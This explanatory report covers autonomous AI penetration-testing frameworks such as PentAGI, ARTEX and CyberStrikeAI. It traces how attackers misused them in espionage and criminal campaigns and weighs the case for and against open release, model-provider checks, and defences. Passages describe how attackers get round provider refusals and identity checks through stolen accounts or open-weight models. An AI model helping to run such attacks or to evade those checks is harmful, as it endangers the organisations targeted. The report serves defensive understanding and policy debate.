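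### ARTEX and its withdrawal

A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, a year and a half after PentAGI. The two tools work similarly. ARTEX was meant for authorised testing, but Cisco Talos reported that attackers were using it within weeks. Most were criminals looking for money or groups with links to China, and their targets included cryptocurrency firms, banks and governments.

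The security company CrowdStrike attributes one large campaign to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 17 October, the group used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on three continents and 19 organisations in the United States. The group broke into telecoms companies in three countries and installed a backdoor (a hidden way to return) at about nine organisations. Many of the other targets may have kept the group out.

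ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, nine days before this campaign began, and said that it would become closed source. Security companies had already linked it to intrusions by state-aligned groups. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal, and by 24 November people had forked it more than 6,900 times.

Intezer found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles between 1 June and 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal.

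| Period in 2026 | New exposed ARTEX consoles per week |
|---|---|
| August | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October | About 140 (estimated) |
| After 8 October | 900 to 1,300 |

The middle figure is an estimate. The other 831 consoles appeared before the withdrawal. If as few appeared in July as in August, about 750 of them came in the five and a half weeks after August.

The withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but the figures do not show that the withdrawal caused the rise, which had begun by early October. CrowdStrike, Google and Cisco Talos all published their warnings in the six weeks after the withdrawal, and many more people heard about ARTEX as a result. Some of them were researchers who set up a console to study it. The new translation also opened ARTEX to people who don't read Chinese, though 80% of the consoles with a readable title still used the Chinese version.

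ARTEX might have spread even faster without the withdrawal. Withdrawal may also slow a tool's development, because public copies no longer receive the original developer's improvements. Console counts can't measure either effect.

### Cairn and CyberStrikeAI

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated attackers who used the open-source framework Cairn. Its report, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), describes the break-ins as autonomous. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations.

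Such success rates are hard to interpret, because a failed attack may go unnoticed. On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents, and every attack it knew of had succeeded, according to its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Swiss cyber chief* that there had been five attacks, three of them on operators of critical infrastructure, and that two had succeeded. The agency may have learned of failed attempts in those three days.

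Attackers misused CyberStrikeAI while it had a commercial owner. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September 2026 and discontinued the open-source version about two months later because of the abuse. In one campaign, described by the Russian company Kaspersky in November, attackers used it against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. Once they were inside a network, it helped them take control of all of it.

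The project's front page included an instruction to test only systems that users owned or had explicit permission to test. The Hacker News observes that this did little to stop attackers. VXControl gives PentAGI's users much the same instruction, and nothing suggests that it works any better.

CyberStrikeAI had over 1,300 forks before ThreatBook removed it, and independent copies are still online. ThreatBook has warned people to question whether these copies are safe and reliable. Withdrawal hurts honest users, who lose the official version and may end up with one that a stranger has altered.

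### The case for open release

The main argument for open release is cost. *PentestAgent* notes that most organisations cannot afford experienced testers. A small company could run PentAGI for little more than the price of model access and find a weakness before an intruder does.

PentAGI's test results weaken this argument somewhat, because it missed many known flaws and reported some that did not exist. Defenders have to check its findings and worry about what it missed, while an attacker may need only one real flaw and loses little when an attempt fails. But defenders can also give the agent login details and documentation that a stranger would not have, and they can test a system before it goes online. Organisations with someone who can check and fix what PentAGI finds are therefore likely to benefit most. The smallest organisations, which feature most in the argument about cost, often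 have no such person.

Open code also lets outsiders inspect a tool. A tester can check where PentAGI sends a client's data, and security companies can study how a framework behaves. ReversingLabs, for example, examined 184 versions of ARTEX from 11 forks to help defenders recognise it. Attackers can read and change the same code, so information about one version soon goes out of date. But keeping the code secret would not stop a capable group from having such a tool. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google attributes what it calls the first fully automated cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent.

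Supporters of open release can also point to Metasploit, which PentAGI uses. When the security researcher HD Moore released it in 2003, critics objected that it would help criminals. Both criminals and defenders used it, and it became a standard tool for professional testers. The comparison works well for PentAGI's individual tools, which were public long before VXControl combined them, but less well for its agents. A Metasploit user traditionally had to understand the target well enough to choose the next step, whereas in PentAGI a model makes that choice.

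Defenders can also test their own systems with a framework that attackers are known to use. A company that wants to know how it would fare against ARTEX needs access to ARTEX, although a commercial product sold only to vetted customers might find the same weaknesses.

VXControl instructs users to have permission for their tests and leaves compliance to them, which implies that they are responsible for misuse. This does not answer the objection that some users will ignore the instruction.

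### The case against open release

Cisco Talos argues that these frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs. CSIRT Italia, the Italian government's incident-response team, similarly warns that even attackers "with little structure" can now reach a level of effectiveness that used to require skilled operators and resources.

The best-documented cases only partly support this view. Vapor Panda, an espionage group, deployed its own backdoor, so it was not a beginner. The main benefit for such groups is probably that they can attack more organisations at once. Less skilled attackers may also be using the frameworks, but detailed reports are less likely to cover them.

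It is also unclear how much skill PentAGI itself replaces. Claude Code found about as many flaws as PentAGI with the same model, so someone who has a good coding agent may gain little from PentAGI. However, the company behind Claude Code can refuse requests and close accounts, while no company can do either if PentAGI runs on an open-weight model.

Speed is a stronger objection, because it matters even when the attacker is an expert. Cisco Talos reports that ARTEX can shorten work that took skilled teams hours or days, and that people may be unable to react in time to stop an attack. Defenders can use the same automation to test more often, and can use AI to respond. But an attacker can act on a finding immediately, while a defender may have to test a fix, get approval and wait until the system can go offline.

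Otto reports that, according to Google's researchers, the tools they studied sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. This helps organisations that monitor their networks around the clock, but others may find the traces only after the attacker has taken what they wanted.

The remaining objection is that open release is permanent. A company that sells a testing product can cut off a customer who misuses it, but VXControl can't stop people who have already downloaded PentAGI from using it, and the licence lets them pass on copies. Supporters of open release can reply that most software has criminal users, and that a mistake in a closed product can also affect many people. Even so, developers can't take back an attack tool once they have published it, so they should consider misuse before the first release.

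### Limiting misuse at the source

GitHub could remove PentAGI, or VXControl could make future versions closed source. GitHub's rules have explicitly allowed dual-use security software since 2021, though the company can restrict material that supports an attack in progress. Removal would make PentAGI harder to find for people with only a casual interest. But ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI both remained available after removal, and PentAGI had more forks in June than CyberStrikeAI had before its removal.

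Even if VXControl closed the source today, old copies could still become more capable without its help, because operators can connect them to newer models.

VXControl could still make the public version safer by having the software check a list of permitted addresses before each command and require human approval for risky actions. These changes would do little against deliberate attacks, because a criminal could use an older version. They would mainly protect clients and their neighbours from honest testers' mistakes, which is a good reason to make them.

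Developers of new frameworks could still give early versions only to testers whose identity they have checked, and publish the code once defenders have had time to prepare. This would exclude some of the students and small organisations that open release is supposed to help. Another developer might also publish a similar tool in the meantime, as Autumn-27 did when PentAGI was already available.

### Checks by model providers

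A company that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests, ask users to verify their identity and close accounts. Unlike removing the repository, these measures affect copies of PentAGI that people have already downloaded, if those copies use the company's model. According to Reed, Google is strengthening its models against misuse and disrupting attackers' projects.

A legitimate test and a crime can involve identical requests. The provider cannot see a tester's contract with the target's owner, so strict refusals also block professionals. Identity checks are a reasonable compromise, because they let verified testers work and make it easier to trace someone who abuses the access.

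They do not cover attackers who use someone else's account. Google has found criminals stealing login details for AI services and reselling access to powerful models. Providers can look for signs of stolen accounts, but for a time the attacker's requests will appear to come from a legitimate customer.

Open-weight models leave a larger gap in provider checks, because an operator can run one on their own hardware without an account. These checks may still be worthwhile if they push attackers towards weaker models, since the choice of model has a large effect on results. That benefit will shrink as open-weight models improve.

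### What defenders can do

Fixing security flaws is the one defense that works regardless of which framework or model an attacker uses. Constantin quotes the head of Switzerland's cyber agency as saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The flaw may be an unpatched program, a weak password or an insecure setting.

Organisations can therefore, in principle, keep these agents out by fixing their flaws first, but many still struggle with prompt patching and strong authentication, which security agencies have recommended for years. Automation also leaves them less time to patch. According to Reed, attackers are using AI to work out what a new security patch fixes, so that they can attack machines that don't have it yet. The Swiss agency now wants organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours, which is difficult for a hospital or power company that cannot easily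 shut down its systems.

Three of the five Swiss attacks that Constantin reported targeted operators of critical infrastructure. For operators that cannot patch within a day, Cisco Talos' advice on limiting the damage matters more. Talos recommends preparing to contain an intrusion quickly and practising the response, because people may not have time to work out a plan once an automated attack has begun.
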